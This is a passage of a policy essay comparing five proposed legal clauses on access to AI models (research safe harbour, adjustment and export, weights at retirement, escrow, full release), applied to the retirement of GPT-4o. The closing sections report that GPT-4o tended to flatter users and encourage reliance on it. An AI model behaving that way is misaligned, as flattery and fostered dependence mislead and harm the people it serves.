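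### Protected research on hosted models

The 2024 decision on digital locks showed that researchers need protection from the provider's control of their accounts as well as from the law. A clause could provide both:

> The provider of a widely used hosted model may not suspend or sue people for good-faith research on it. Researchers approved by a public body are entitled to the access their study requires, on the provider's own computers if necessary.

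Some companies already accept the first sentence voluntarily. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour, in which an organisation promises to authorise good-faith testing of its AI systems and legally protect the testers. The second sentence is more demanding. It might entitle a university to test a model with its filters off, or to search its training data for the novelist who wants to know whether a company used her story. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires very large online platforms to give vetted researchers access to data.

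The clause would give the study half of freedom 1 to a small number of people, and other users would benefit only from what those people publish. The provider would pay for staff and computing, and the public body would need enough expertise to judge proposals.

The most serious difficulty is deciding who counts as a researcher. Attackers can claim to be acting in good faith, and a provider that can't suspend suspicious accounts might fail to stop them. A lax approval process would admit impostors, but a strict one would exclude amateurs, who sometimes find important faults. The clause could lower the risk by letting providers suspend an account at once and requiring them to restore it if an independent reviewer decides the research was genuine. Free software supporters would also object that permission for a few experts is not freedom for users. They would be right, but the clause does not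 prevent anyone from asking for broader rights.

### A right to adjust a hosted model and take the result elsewhere

Most people use hosted models, so a clause for them would have to give them some control without a download:

> Users of a hosted model may adjust its behaviour within published safety limits. They may take their instructions, examples, conversations and the adjusted model to another service, in a form that works there.

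The clause places the whole duty on the provider. It secures part of the freedom to change a model, but users would learn little about how the model works. Everything the clause covers is easy to export except the adjusted model, which needs the original weights. A provider could comply only by releasing those weights or licensing the model to a competing host.

Without the words "and the adjusted model", the clause would be much weaker but workable. A user who had written 500 examples of good Welsh conversation could take them to a hosting firm and fine-tune an open-weight model. To be of real use, this version would also have to override terms that forbid people from training other models on the replies they have received. Similarly, the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to let customers move their data to a competitor, but lets providers withhold their own trade secrets and protected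 works.

Letting people adjust models is expensive for providers, which have to check that each variant still meets their safety limits. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. The strongest objection to the full clause is that providers would stop offering adjustment if they could, and a law that forced them to continue would amount to compulsory release of the weights. Developers who fear distillation object to the weaker version because a competitor could collect replies from thousands of accounts and claim to be exporting its own conversations. A limit on export volume would remove most of this risk, since an individual needs far fewer replies than a competing laboratory.

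### Weights at retirement

A developer loses least by sharing a model it no longer sells. A clause could therefore apply only at that point:

> A provider that withdraws a widely used model must publish its weights and the code needed to run it. If publication would be dangerous, the provider must instead deposit them with an independent custodian, which may let approved firms host the model.

Businesses already use a similar arrangement, called escrow, for ordinary software. A third party keeps a copy of the source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program.

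Publication would secure freedoms 0, 2 and 3, the freedom to change the model, and whatever study is possible without the training data. Escrow would secure none of these, because users would depend on the hosting firm as they had on the developer. It would at least keep the model available, and users could choose between firms if the custodian approved several.

Storage would cost very little. The larger burdens are the risk test, the custodian's security and the loss of secrets, because an old model may reveal methods that its successors still use. The developer might also lose some customers to free copies of the old model. A provider could avoid the duty by making old models slow or expensive instead of formally withdrawing them, so the clause would have to define withdrawal broadly.

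The strongest objection is that nobody can reverse publication if the risk test turns out to be wrong. A model that seems harmless today might become dangerous when people connect it to better tools. Escrow reduces this risk but creates a new one, because a custodian that held many companies' models would attract thieves.

In the United States, the clause could also face a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, so a government that makes a company disclose them may owe it compensation. The case concerned pesticide data, and the court found no right to compensation for data the company had submitted knowing that the government might disclose it. A retirement clause would probably be safer if it applied only to models launched after it became law, since developers could then take it into account.

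### Full release

The Free Software Foundation's position, turned into law, would read roughly like this:

> Anyone who offers a model to the public must publish its weights, training code and training data, under terms that allow all four freedoms.

This is the only one of the five clauses that secures all four freedoms in full. It would let universities run experiments like the one on OLMo on models that people actually use. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* would go further and require enough detail for others to rebuild the model bit for bit. The developer would also have to record the software tools and hardware configuration.

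The drawbacks of full release are correspondingly large, since developers would lose income and defenders would lose their head start. The strongest objection is that most developers could not lawfully publish the novels, news articles and personal details in their training data. A legislature could accept a description of the data instead, as the Open Source Initiative and inno3 do. That would solve the legal problem, but it would rule out some of the research that makes full release attractive, and the danger and the lost income would remain.

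| Clause | Who bears the duty | Freedoms secured | Main cost | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Developers that distribute models; the state | Study and change (1), for one's own copy | Less control through licences | Developers may publish or unlock fewer models |
| Research access | Providers of widely used hosted models; a public approving body | Study only, for a few people | Staff, computing and vetting | Attackers may pose as researchers |
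| Adjust and export | Providers of hosted models | Some change, little study | Fine-tuning service and safety checks | Full export amounts to releasing the weights |
| Release or escrow at retirement | Providers that withdraw a model; a custodian | All except full study if published; none in escrow | Risk test, security and some trade secrets | Nobody can reverse a mistaken release |
| Full release | Everyone who offers a model to the public | All four | Income, secrecy and time for defenders | Developers have no right to publish much of the data |

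### What the clauses would have done for GPT-4o

The five clauses would have had very different effects on the people who lost GPT-4o in February 2026. A ban on penalties would have barely helped them, because OpenAI never distributed the model and they had no copy to modify. It would protect those who fine-tuned an open-weight substitute, but most of those models' licences already allow that.

Research access would have partly met the campaign's demands for an explanation, though it would not have let anyone keep talking to GPT-4o. Independent researchers could have examined how often the model flattered people or encouraged them to rely on it, and whether its successors were any better. They would also need access to continue after the model was retired. The researchers who sought the exemption in 2024 complained that providers withdraw or alter models during a study.

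With a right to export, users could have taken their conversations and instructions to another service and trained a substitute without worrying about OpenAI's terms. This would have suited someone who mainly wanted the model's manner. The full version of the clause would have let a customer who had fine-tuned GPT-4o leave with a working copy, and the weights could then have spread from that customer to everyone else.

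The retirement clause comes closest to what the campaign asked for. GPT-4o was widely used and would probably pass a test for biological and cyber risks. Once the weights were released, a firm with suitable servers could have hosted the model for people who couldn't run it at home. The clause would have to specify which version OpenAI had to release and whether the system prompt was included. The campaign requested only text weights, which is a sensible limit because a model that can also speak might help people imitate someone's voice.

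GPT-4o's tendency to flatter and to encourage reliance would still remain in every copy, and no company could correct it for everyone. A custodian could require hosting firms to warn users and exclude children, which is a reason to prefer escrow to publication for a companion model, even one that would otherwise be safe to publish. A clause that applied only to future models would also have come too late for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024.

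Full release would have given users everything the retirement clause would provide, from launch day, along with the training data, which hardly any of them wanted. Researchers could have searched that data for the examples that taught the model to flatter people. But OpenAI could not lawfully have published all the books and web pages it trained on, so under a strict full-release clause it could not have offered GPT-4o to the public.
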